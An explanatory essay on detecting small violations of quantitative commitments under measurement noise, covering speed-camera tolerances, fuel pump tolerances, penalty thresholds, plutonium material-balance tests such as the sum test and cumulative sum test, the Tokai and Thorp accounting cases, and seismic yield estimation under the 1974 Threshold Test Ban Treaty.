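# Detecting Small Deviations from Commitments When Actions Are a Matter of Degree

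## Small deviations, noisy measurements and alarm thresholds

Many laws, treaties and contracts limit a quantity, such as how much of a pollutant a factory emits, how much oil a country pumps or how fast someone drives. The party chooses how much to do (a continuous action), so it can break its commitment by a little. Whoever checks compliance (the monitor) has only an imperfect measurement of the quantity, and a small violation looks much like measurement error. If the monitor acts on every reading above the limit, it will punish parties who complied, but if it waits for readings too large for error to explain, it can miss small violations, and a party that knows the monitor's threshold can exploit this.

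Speed limits are an everyday example. On a British road with a 30 mph limit, a driver recorded by a camera at 34 mph will usually not be penalised. *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)* (Hatton, 2025) sets out the thresholds that the National Police Chiefs' Council recommends. An approved camera may overstate a car's speed by at most 2 mph (3% at speeds above 66 mph), so a driver doing exactly 30 mph could be recorded at up to 32 mph. Police normally allow another 3 mph before they act. From 35 mph they offer a speed awareness course or issue a fixed penalty (a fine and three penalty points), and from 50 mph they summon the driver to court.

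A monitor's tolerance band is the range of readings it accepts without acting, and its alarm threshold is the reading above which it declares a possible violation. Camera error explains only 2 mph of the 5 mph band here, and the rest is policy. Hatton concedes that publishing the thresholds has created a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers understand that nobody is likely to stop them below 35. Northern Ireland's police, PSNI (2025), confirmed that they follow the guidance when replying to someone who already knew its usual shorthand, 10% plus 2 mph. New South Wales has no official 10% allowance, according to NRMA's *Is there a 10 percent tolerance on speed limits*, and about 60% of the speeding fines there in 2025–26 were for 10 km/h or less over the limit. Small violations can therefore be most of what a monitor finds when it looks for them.

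A driver who does 60 mph in a 30 mph zone is defecting outright, and any working speed camera will show it. A driver who does 34 every day is shading, which means doing slightly less, or taking slightly more, than promised. Salami tactics increase the deviation in steps. The driver does 34 this month, 37 the next month when nothing much happens, then 40, and reaches a speed that would have brought a serious response had it come all at once. Shading depends on staying inside the tolerance band, but salami tactics can work in full view, as Iran's step-by-step nuclear breaches did, provided that each step seems too small to be worth a fight.

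A monitor has to measure, judge and respond, and it can do one of these well and another badly. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for the political judgment about whether a party is complying, and treats enforcement as a separate matter of incentives and sanctions. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, considers detection fairly technical, but says the questions of who decides that an activity is illegal and what to do about it are largely political. He thinks the response has probably been the weakest part of verification, and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. In speed enforcement, the camera measures, the police judge the reading against a table of thresholds, and the responses are a course, a fine or a summons. A more accurate camera would not get drivers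 penalised for doing 34 mph as long as the police keep the threshold at 35.

### The test on a single reading

Let d be the true deviation, the amount by which a party exceeds its limit. The monitor sees d plus noise. NIST, the American standards institute, explains noise to trainee inspectors with the example of a bathroom scale. If you step off and on again, the indicated weight often changes by a pound or so for no identifiable reason. Over many trials, such errors cluster around their average. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely they spread, and about 99.7% of them fall within 3σ of the average.

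Suppose that the noise averages zero and follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The monitor picks a number z and sounds the alarm when the reading exceeds zσ. Two functions describe what happens next:

- φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point u, which equals e^(−u²/2)/√(2π).
- Φ(u) is the area under that curve to the left of u, or the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below u.

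Write the noise as σε, where ε is a standard normal draw. The alarm sounds if d + σε > zσ, which is the same as ε > z − d/σ. Because the curve is symmetric, the chance of this is

Φ(d/σ − z).

This is the detection probability for a deviation of size d. Setting d to zero gives Φ(−z), the probability that a fully compliant party triggers a false alarm. The monitor controls z but usually has little control over σ in the short run, so it has to reduce false alarms by raising z, which also lowers the detection probability.

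| False alarm probability | z | Alarm at d = 0.5σ | Alarm at d = 1σ | Alarm at d = 2σ | Alarm at d = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.282 | 22% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 5% | 1.645 | 13% | 26% | 64% | 91% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 3% | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.5% | 2% | 14% | 46% |

At a 5% false alarm probability, a deviation of half a standard deviation sets off the alarm about 13% of the time. A deviation equal to the threshold sets it off half the time, since noise is as likely to lower the reading as to raise it. The chance of detection reaches 95% only for deviations of about 3.3σ or more.

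The 13% detection rate overstates the test's usefulness, because a compliant party would trigger the same alarm 5% of the time. If half of all parties comply and half shade by 0.5σ, about 28% of the alarms will fall on compliant parties. Passing the test is even less informative, since it lowers the probability that a party is shading only from 50% to 48%.

### Random error and bias

Everything so far concerns random error, which differs from one reading to the next. Averaging n independent readings reduces the standard deviation of this error from σ to σ/√n. Four readings therefore halve it, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce bias, which is an error that pushes every reading the same way.

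A small instrument bias can make the test unreliable. If an instrument reads low by half a standard deviation and the monitor doesn't know it, the false alarm probability falls from 5% to about 1.6%, and a party that shades by half a standard deviation triggers the alarm only 5% of the time, the same rate as a compliant party measured with a sound instrument. If the instrument reads high by the same amount, compliant parties trigger the alarm 13% of the time. Because the readings depend only on the sum of the deviation and the bias, taking more readings from the same instrument cannot distinguish steady shading from a steady instrument fault. A party accused on such evidence can always blame the instrument, so the monitor needs an outside check.

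To test a petrol pump, an American inspector draws five gallons into a calibrated measure and compares the volume with the pump's display. NIST's tolerance is 6 cubic inches either way for a pump in use, about half of one per cent, and 3 cubic inches for a newly installed one. The looser figure allows for wear. *Specifications, Tolerances, and Other Technical Requirements for Weighing and Measuring Devices* (Baucom, Benham and colleagues, 2025), the main American rulebook, describes a tolerance as small enough to prevent serious harm to buyer or seller, but not so small that accurate equipment becomes disproportionately expensive. The tolerance therefore reflects the cost of equipment as well as measurement noise. The rulebook also requires the combined error and uncertainty of the inspector's measure to be less than a third of the pump's tolerance.

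A station owner could exploit that band by setting every pump to deliver 4 cubic inches short on five gallons. This would withhold about 0.35% of the fuel that customers pay for, and each pump, tested alone, would usually pass. Baucom and colleagues tell owners not to do this and to aim as close to zero error as practicable. That is only advice, but under an enforceable rule, equipment at one place of business does not count as properly maintained if its errors are predominantly in the owner's favour, even when every device is within tolerance. Without deliberate bias, errors should fall on both sides. If each of ten pumps is equally likely to err either way, the chance that all ten favour the owner is 1 in 1,024.

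That calculation assumes that the pumps err independently, but a faulty batch of meters could all err in the same direction without anyone having tampered with them. The rule handles this by making the owner responsible for the bias whatever its cause, so the inspector never has to prove intent.

### When the first small deviation pays

Whether a party will shade depends on what it gains and what an alarm costs it. Let b be the gain from each unit of deviation, and let L be the penalty for any alarm, whatever the size of the violation behind it. A party that deviates by d expects

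bd − LΦ(d/σ − z).

A compliant party expects −LΦ(−z), because false alarms cost it something too. To see whether the first small step away from compliance pays, take the slope of the payoff at d = 0. One more unit of deviation brings in b for certain. It raises the chance of an alarm by φ(z)/σ, and so raises the expected penalty by Lφ(z)/σ. Slight shading is unprofitable only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means

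L ≥ bσ/φ(z).

A party gains bσ by deviating one standard deviation, so bσ is a natural unit for the penalty. At a 5% false alarm probability, φ(z) is about 0.103, and the penalty must be at least 9.7bσ. The minimum rises to 37.5bσ at 1% and nearly 300bσ at 0.1%. Halving σ at the same false alarm probability halves the necessary penalty.

The steep rise from 9.7 to 37.5 comes from the shape of the bell curve. A monitor that wants few false alarms sets its threshold far out in the tail, where the curve is low and a small shift in the true quantity hardly changes the chance of an alarm. A party deciding whether to shade cares about that change, because it would face most of the alarm risk even if it complied fully. So a monitor that reduces false alarms needs a heavier penalty to deter slight shading, and may encourage it by leaving the penalty unchanged.

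Compliant parties may still prefer the stricter threshold with the heavier penalty. If the penalty is set just high enough in each case, a compliant party's expected loss from false alarms is about 0.49bσ at the 5% setting and 0.37bσ at the 1% setting. The economist Gary Becker similarly argued that an enforcer can spend less on detection, raise the penalty, and keep the expected penalty the same. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) starts from Becker's argument but notes that almost no real penalty schedule looks like this. A monitor may not be able to impose a penalty of 37.5bσ for a reading slightly over the line, and people may not believe the threat.

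Suppose that it can't. Take a false alarm probability of 5% and a penalty of 5bσ, so that bσ/L = 0.2, which is roughly half the penalty that the condition requires. Suppose too that no party can deviate by more than 4σ, perhaps because something larger would be obvious by other means. The payoff is flat where φ(d/σ − z) = 0.2, and the bell curve has that height at −1.175 and +1.175. Adding z = 1.645 gives two candidates. At d = 0.47σ the payoff reaches a peak, and at d = 2.82σ it reaches a trough, after which it climbs again. That leaves three points to compare:

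- Full compliance is worth −0.05L, the cost of false alarms.
- A deviation of 0.47σ is worth about −0.026L.
- The largest possible deviation, 4σ, is worth about −0.19L.

The party does best by shading by about half a standard deviation. The alarm then sounds 12% of the time, compared with 5% for a party that complies, and the shader recovers nearly half of what it would have lost to false alarms. The penalty deters large violations inside the cap and is too weak only against small ones, so a monitor that judged its system by the absence of large violations would think it was succeeding.

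The cap on deviations matters because a party that has already gone far enough to make an alarm nearly certain incurs the penalty L only once and keeps the gain from every further unit. Without a cap, any deviation beyond about 4.9σ would leave the party better off than modest shading in this example. Raising the penalty to 9.7bσ removes the reason to shade slightly, but a party able to deviate by more than about 9.2σ would still prefer doing so to complying. If the penalty falls below about 2.5bσ, the trough disappears and every extra unit leaves the party better off, so it deviates all the way to the cap.

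A penalty that rises with the size of the violation would discourage the largest violations. Economists call this marginal deterrence, the idea that someone who has committed a moderate offence should still have something to lose by committing a severe one. Bond and Hagerty model an enforcer who sees noisy signals of what two people did and has the resources to investigate only one of them. Each person chooses no crime, moderate crime or severe crime. Lowering the penalty for moderate crime leads some people to choose it over severe crime, but it also leads some who would have committed no crime to choose it. In their model, some reduction always does more good than harm when crime is already widespread and investigators are overstretched. When crime is low, a reduction often does more harm than good, and the maximum penalty for moderate offences can be best. A monitor mainly worried about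 small deviations is closer to this low-crime case.

Proportionate punishment, meaning punishment no larger than the violation, makes small deviations very hard to deter. Suppose that an alarm leads to an investigation that reveals the true d, and that the penalty is k times the party's gain, counting any forfeited gain. This has the advantage that a compliant party loses nothing after a false alarm. But a party that deviates very slightly is penalized only about as often as a false alarm occurs. To make the deviation unprofitable, k must be at least 20 when the false alarm probability is 5%, and at least 100 when it is 1%. If the monitor only takes back the gain (k = 1), every deviation remains profitable on average.

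The condition L ≥ bσ/φ(z) rests on other assumptions besides the fixed penalty. One is that the monitor takes a single reading. A monitor that adds up many readings can catch steady shading that no single reading would reveal, as plutonium accountants try to do. Another is that the noise is normal. Normal noise has no hard limit, so even the smallest deviation slightly raises the chance of an alarm. Speed cameras are different. If a camera never overstates speed by more than 2 mph and the police act only on readings of 35 or more, a driver doing a true 32 mph in a 30 zone cannot trigger the alarm, so no fine, however large, gives that driver a reason to slow down. Drivers who have worked this out could be expected to follow the pseudo speed limit.

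The test also holds the monitor's effort fixed, whereas *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) lets it vary. In this model, an offender chooses how much to violate, and the enforcer either commits beforehand to one level of investigation for all violations or waits and matches the investigation to the size of the violation. Committing deters more directly but wastes effort on small cases. Waiting saves effort and gives the offender a reason to keep the violation small, since smaller violations draw less investigation. Waiting suits an enforcer whose sanctions are too low to deter much anyway, while commitment suits one that can step up its investigations cheaply. Leshem and Tabbach suggest that this may explain the tacit bargains people often suspect between police and organised crime, in which the police hold back as long as the gangs show restraint.

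## Plutonium accounting: detecting removals spread over many months

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none goes missing from plants in countries that have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build such weapons. A large plant handles several tonnes of plutonium a year and a bomb needs only a few kilograms, so even a small percentage error in measurement can hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. An operator could also take the material in small amounts over many months, so that no single month's loss would stand out.

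### The material balance

Inspectors rely on bookkeeping. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock at the end. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, write this as

MUF = I₀ + D − I₁,

where I₀ is the opening stock, D is the net inflow and I₁ is the closing stock. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a plant opens the month with 40 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 296 kg, it should hold 44 kg. If a measurement finds only 42.5 kg, the MUF is 1.5 kg.

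With perfect measurements and no losses, the MUF would be zero. In practice every term contains measurement error, and some plutonium sticks to equipment or leaves with the waste. The MUF is therefore rarely zero even at an honest plant, and it is sometimes negative, as if plutonium had appeared.

Most of the figures come from the operator, who may have a reason to falsify them. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual check: inspectors pick items at random, measure them again, and look for large differences from the operator's figures or a trend in those differences. The tests below assume the operator's figures are genuine, so they depend on this check working.

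In 1977, an IAEA advisory group proposed numerical goals for inspectors. Its central figure is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The group wanted inspectors to have a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of that much, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives the detection deadlines in force at the time as one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium in spent fuel. The IAEA could allow longer in countries where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material. It had accepted the advisory group's numbers as guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

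Cochran thinks these goals are too loose. The IAEA itself estimated that a prepared state would need only one to three weeks to turn plutonium compounds into weapon parts, which is less than the one-month deadline. He also argues for cutting the significant quantity from 8 kg to about 1 kg. Bonner and colleagues, most of whom worked at the IAEA, were still using 8 kg in 2017.

A loss must be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the balance to be detected with 95% probability, so the standard deviation must be no more than 2.4 kg to meet the goal of detecting an 8 kg loss. Bonner and colleagues say that plants with a large throughput cannot achieve this.

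In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the smallest plutonium loss that inspectors could reliably detect at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year (reported in Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). This threshold is 3.29 times the relative measurement uncertainty times the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. With 1% uncertainty and one inventory a year, Miller got 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

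Miller's figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year and a standard deviation of about 75 kg. The alarm threshold would be about 123 kg. An operator who removed 8 kg would set off the alarm 6.2% of the time, compared with 5% for one who removed nothing.

The IAEA had responded by adopting a second, looser goal based on what its instruments could do. According to Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, the IAEA had dropped the looser goal by 1991. But in 2001 it still expected a measurement uncertainty of 1% at reprocessing plants. Rokkasho was in start-up testing when Lyman wrote, and he had seen no report that inspectors could meet the 8 kg goal there.

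More frequent inventories make a sudden removal easier to detect because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. If Rokkasho took inventory every week, about 144 kg would pass through in each period, and 1% of that is only 1.4 kg. Miller found that weekly inventories would catch the sudden removal of 8 kg. But a full inventory takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment before they can measure what was in it. Plants therefore use "near-real-time accountancy", in which they estimate the stock inside running equipment and draw up balances every few days or weeks. An operator can respond by removing a small amount in each period.

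### Why the best test ignores the monthly results

Suppose the operator wants to remove a total of M kilograms and can divide the removal over n periods in any way. The inspector sees n balances and may use any test whose overall false alarm probability is at most α. Both sides choose their plans before the first period, and they care only about whether the inspector detects the removal, not when. The operator wants to minimize the probability of detection, and the inspector wants to maximize it.

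The measurement errors follow a multivariate normal distribution, so each error is normal and the errors may be related to one another. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a table with the variance of each balance on its diagonal. Its other entries show how strongly the errors in two balances rise and fall together. If 1 is a column of n ones and 1′ is the same ones as a row, then Σ1 lists the row totals of the table, and 1′Σ1 is the sum of all its entries, which is also the variance of the n balances added together.

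Avenhaus and Zamir set M to 1 for convenience. With M put back, their theorem has three parts:

- The inspector's best test adds up the n balances and sounds the alarm if the total exceeds z√(1′Σ1), where z is the usual multiplier for the chosen false alarm probability (1.645 for 5%).
- The operator's best plan is to remove m = M × Σ1/(1′Σ1), where m lists the amounts for each period.
- The detection probability is then Φ(M/√(1′Σ1) − z).

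The proof has two parts, one for the inspector and one for the operator. The inspector can guarantee the stated detection probability by testing the sum, because every plan the operator could choose raises the expected total by exactly M.

Now suppose that the operator follows the plan m and the inspector knows it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, the most powerful test against a known plan uses the quantity m′Σ⁻¹x, where x is the list of balances and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. If m is proportional to Σ1, Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel, leaving the sum of the balances. So even an inspector who knows the plan can do no better than to test the sum, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

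In the sum, each month's closing stock cancels against the next month's opening stock, leaving the first opening stock plus all the net inflow minus the last closing stock. The best test is therefore the one an inspector would use without any intermediate inventories. This result holds only because early detection does not count as an advantage in the theorem.

If the errors in different months are independent, the operator should remove an amount each month in proportion to that month's error variance. With standard deviations of 1 kg in one month and 3 kg in the next, the variances are 1 and 9, so the operator takes a tenth of the total in the first month and the rest in the second. If the variance is the same every month, the operator should remove equal amounts.

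In the model, the operator gains nothing and the inspector loses nothing unless the total amount removed reaches M. This differs from speeding, where the driver gains a little from each extra mile per hour.

### Twelve months and 8 kg

In this example, twelve monthly balances have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 2 kg. The operator wants to remove 8 kg, and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year.

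The inspector can test each month separately. Keeping the yearly false alarm probability at 5% requires a monthly probability of 0.43%, because 0.9957 to the twelfth power is about 0.95. That puts the monthly alarm threshold at 2.63 standard deviations, or 5.3 kg. If the operator takes all 8 kg in one month, the alarm has about a 91% chance of sounding that month. If the operator instead takes 0.67 kg every month, the alarm has a 1.1% chance of sounding in any given month and about a 12% chance over the year.

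The alternative is to test the yearly total, which has a standard deviation of 2 × √12, or 6.9 kg, so the alarm threshold is 11.4 kg. The detection probability is Φ(8/6.93 − 1.645), or about 31%, no matter how the operator divides the removal among the months.

| How the operator takes 8 kg | Separate monthly tests | Sum test |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 91% | 31% |
| 4 kg in each of two months | 46% | 31% |
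| 2 kg in each of four months | 19% | 31% |
| 0.67 kg in each of twelve months | 12% | 31% |

The separate tests look better if the operator is careless. An operator who knows about them will spread the removal out, so the inspector should compare the figures for a spread-out removal, 12% and 31%. Running both tests at full sensitivity would produce more false alarms than running either one alone.

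A detection probability of 31% may still be enough to deter. Suppose the operator gains 1 from a successful removal and loses b if detected, and false alarms cause no loss. With a detection probability of p, removal is worthwhile only if 1 − p is greater than bp. At 31% the operator will comply if b is more than about 2.2, while at 12% b must be above 7.2. Avenhaus and Zamir find that unless the inspector commits to a threshold in advance, the operator still cheats with some probability in equilibrium, because the inspector has no reason to be strict with an operator who always complies. An inspector who commits to a threshold slightly stricter than the equilibrium one can make compliance the better choice.

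If the operator takes three years to remove the same 8 kg and the inspector tests the three-year total, the detection probability falls to 16%, because measurement error has accumulated over the three years while the amount removed is unchanged.

### When the errors are related

Real balances are not independent, because neighbouring periods share an inventory. If the plant overstates its stock at the end of January, January's balance comes out too low and February's too high by the same amount. Bonner and colleagues give an example of a plant with a large inventory and a small monthly flow, where the correlation between neighbouring balances is −0.48. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the errors always cancelled exactly.)

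This kind of correlation helps the sum test because the shared errors cancel in the total. With the correlations from that example and the same monthly standard deviation of 2 kg, the sum test would detect the 8 kg removal about 81% of the time instead of 31%. Only the inventories at the beginning and end of the year still contribute errors to the total, so the operator's best plan is now to take about a quarter of the material in the first month, a quarter in the last, and about 5% in each month between.

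Calibration errors have the opposite effect, because a bias that lasts all year accumulates from one balance to the next. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) modeled a plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and draws up a material balance every five working days. Each balance has a standard deviation of 4 kg. The total over 60 balances has a standard deviation of 154 kg if the plant never recalibrates its instruments, compared with about 21 kg if calibration errors were independent from one period to the next.

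This is the difference between inspectors being able to reliably detect a loss of about 508 kg and one of about 68 kg. The 154 kg is about 1% of the 15 tonnes that pass through in 60 periods, which matches the uncertainty Miller assumed for Rokkasho. So most of the problem at a large plant may be bias, which frequent recalibration would reduce.

### Catching a removal before it is complete

An inspector who tests only the yearly total might not learn until December that plutonium was removed in January. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium into weapon parts takes one to three weeks, so the operator could have finished long before then. *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) distinguishes sure detection from timely detection and shows that the two aims call for different tests. Someone has to decide how much certainty to give up for earlier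 detection, and cannot do so from statistics alone.

Avenhaus and Zamir studied the trade-off in a game with two periods. The operator first removes part of the critical amount. Both sides see the first balance, and the inspector either raises the alarm or waits. If there is no alarm, the operator can complete the removal or stop, and the inspector decides again after seeing the second balance. Late detection adds to the inspector's loss in proportion to how much the operator took early.

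Both sides use thresholds. The operator stops if the first balance is too high, and the inspector is stricter in the second period if the first balance was high. When delay does no harm and the operator cannot stop midway, the inspector never acts on the first balance, and the sum test is again the solution.

When the model included a cost of delay, the equations were too complicated to solve exactly, so Avenhaus and Zamir computed equilibria of a simple form, in which the operator either complies or follows one fixed plan. They conjectured, but did not prove, that equilibria take this form. In these equilibria the operator never uses the option to stop, because any first balance high enough to deter the operator also triggers the alarm.

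In one set of results, a twelvefold increase in the penalty for delayed detection halved the inspector's first-period threshold. The operator responded by taking 30% of the material in the first period instead of about half. Despite these changes in strategy, the overall detection probability rose only from 54% to 56%, while the false alarm probability rose from 15% to 20%.

### The cumulative sum test

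For longer sequences, accountants borrowed a method from factory quality control. The cumulative sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of small excesses. It has two settings, a reference value k and an alarm limit h, and works as follows:

1. Start the running total at zero.
2. After each period, subtract k from the new balance and add the result to the running total.
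3. If the running total is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Sound the alarm if the running total is above h.

In symbols, Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − k), where xᵢ is the latest balance and Sᵢ is the running total. Subtracting k makes the total drift downwards when nothing is missing. Bonner and colleagues recommend setting k to half the loss per period that the inspector most wants to catch. The reset in step 3 stops a plant from using low balances in earlier months to offset later losses.

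Suppose again that each monthly balance has a standard deviation of 2 kg, and set k to 1 kg and h to 8 kg. If the first six balances are 3.1, −0.4, 4.0, 2.6, 1.2 and 4.3 kg, the running total is 2.1, 0.7, 3.7, 5.3, 5.5 and then 8.8 kg, so it passes h and the alarm sounds in the sixth month. Even the largest balance, 4.3 kg, is unremarkable by itself, since a plant with no removals would exceed it about once in five years.

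A test that runs forever will eventually give a false alarm, so its yearly false alarm probability is no longer a complete description. Avenhaus and colleagues use the average time to an alarm instead. For a chart that checks each reading separately, this is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm in one period. For the cumulative sum test it requires solving an equation numerically. With the settings above, an honest plant waits about 336 months, or 28 years, for a false alarm. A single-reading chart has the same false alarm rate if its threshold is 5.5 kg, which allows a fair comparison:

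| Amount removed each month | Cumulative sum test: average months to alarm | Single-reading chart: average months to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 336 | 336 |
| 1 kg | 27 | 82 |
| 2 kg | 8 | 25 |
| 4 kg | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 8 kg | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The cumulative sum test is about three times as fast against slow removals and somewhat slower against very large ones. It is still too slow for the IAEA's purposes in this example. An operator who takes 2 kg a month has 8 kg after four months, but the test takes about eight months on average to raise an alarm, by which time the operator has taken about 17 kg.

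No single pair of settings works well for both fast and slow removals, so inspectors often run two cumulative sum tests together. One has a large k and a small h to detect a sudden loss quickly, and the other has a small k and a large h to detect a slow one. The inspectors raise the thresholds enough to keep the combined false alarm probability at 5%.

When balances are correlated, the inspector needs to first replace each one with its surprise, the difference between that balance and the value expected from earlier ones. These surprises are independent if Σ is right. Bonner and colleagues simulated 13 tests on twelve monthly balances from the plant with the −0.48 correlation, with an evenly spread removal totalling 3.6 monthly standard deviations. Separate monthly tests detected the removal 7% of the time, and a cumulative sum test on the raw balances detected it 18% of the time. Applying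 the cumulative sum test to the surprises raised detection to 71%, and using two such tests together raised it to 74%. A test designed for that exact removal plan, which no inspector would know in advance, detected it 82% of the time.

The results were much worse when shared calibration errors caused correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between the balances. Even the test designed for the exact removal plan then detected the evenly spread removal only 11% of the time.

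Avenhaus and colleagues found a way to detect some operators' removals despite instrument bias. They simulated the loss of 50 kg from their model plant in nine patterns, each lasting at most 40 of the 60 periods. A cumulative sum test on the raw balances caught the loss about 9% of the time, but the same kind of test on the surprises caught it at least 94% of the time in every pattern. This is probably because the periods without removals reveal the instruments' bias, so the removal stands out as a change. An operator who takes the same amount in every period leaves no removal-free periods for comparison. The sum test would detect the loss of 50 kg under that plan about 9% of the time, and the theorem implies that no other test could guarantee a higher detection rate against every possible plan.

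All these methods require the inspector to know Σ, which in practice has to be estimated. Burr and Hamada (2014) found that a joint cumulative sum test on the surprises is robust to modest errors in the estimate on average across many idealised plants, but not necessarily at any one plant. Bonner and colleagues tested a removal over four months, with the size of the random errors uncertain by 30% and that of the systematic errors by 50%. The detection probability ranged from 11% to 92% for a test on the running sum of raw balances, and from 96% to 100% for the cumulative sum test on the surprises.

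### Tokai and Thorp

A factory in Tokai, Japan, made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that a lot of powder was sticking to the equipment. PNC and the American laboratory at Los Alamos built a system to measure this residue in place. The accounts showed a discrepancy for years before anyone resolved it, and Lyman reports that by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg.

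The missing plutonium may all have been inside the equipment. But the measuring system had an uncertainty of about 15%, partly from bias, which for 69 kg is more than 10 kg. The IAEA therefore could not rule out, at its usual 95% confidence, that someone had taken a significant quantity. It asked PNC to cut open the sealed boxes in which staff handled the powder and measure the residue directly, but PNC refused.

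The dispute went on until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the factory down, recovered the powder and replaced equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. The accounting had worked in that it showed a large and growing gap, but no rule forced the operator to explain it by a certain date.

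A separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had an even larger gap. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the incoming fuel was estimated to contain. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

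The leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, is a better test of how quickly accounting detects a loss, because plutonium actually left the process. A pipe broke that fed one of the two tanks where the plant measured incoming material. About 83 cubic metres of solution escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody noticed for about eight months, although the loss averaged more than 20 kg of plutonium a month, or over two significant quantities.

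The first warning did come from the accounts, in March 2005, when the plant's safeguards department found an unusual difference between the amount of material shipped to the plant and the amount measured there. Several of the safety instruments were not working properly at the time, and staff needed another month to confirm the leak. Thorp's owner, BNFL, had co-written a 2001 paper describing the plant's near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. After the leak, BNFL wrote that its accounting system was meant to produce overall balances, not to track material in near real time. Euratom, the European inspectorate, ran its own statistical tests on the plant's data, but Lyman found no sign that it had noticed the problem any earlier.

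The models end the game at the alarm, so they leave out the kind of long argument that followed at Tokai. In 1982, Avenhaus described a statistical alarm as only a first level of action, with further checks to follow before anyone accuses the operator. Three years later, he and his colleagues wrote that there was still no generally accepted procedure for those checks. Even a good test is much less of a deterrent to an operator who expects years of discussion after an alarm.

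Lyman wants inspectors to accept more false alarms, as airport security does, because the theft of enough plutonium for even one bomb would be catastrophic. This would help at a plant whose errors are not much larger than 8 kg. It would do little at a plant like the one in Miller's calculation, where the standard deviation is 75 kg. Raising the false alarm probability there from 5% to 20% would raise the chance of detecting an 8 kg removal from 6% to only 23%, so nearly all the additional alarms would occur even if nothing had been taken. Inspectors at such plants also use cameras, containment measures and remote radiation detectors, but Bonner and colleagues consider it difficult to quantify how likely these measures are to detect a removal.

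## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests: error and bias in measuring a rival

Unlike plutonium inspectors, who can work inside the plant they are checking, the United States had to estimate the size of Soviet nuclear tests from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War. In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned both countries from testing nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. That is the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT and more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit applied from 31 March 1976. Both countries said they would observe it, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. Between those years, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, based mostly on a correction for geology.

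The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining within the American government, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger learned that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing below 150, and raised the proposal to that figure. American officials thought they could monitor any of the three limits from abroad. They probably settled on 150 because it interfered least with their own weapons programme.

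### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. American analysts relied on P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and usually arrive first. At each station they calculated

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C,

where A is the size of the ground motion, T is the length of one cycle of the wave and C corrects for distance. They averaged m over many stations and converted it into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula of the form

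m = a + b log₁₀Y + s.

The constants a and b came from American and French explosions of known yield, and s is a correction for the test site. The American values were classified, but *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives a relation for the main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀Y. A 150-kiloton explosion there has a magnitude of about 6.20. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

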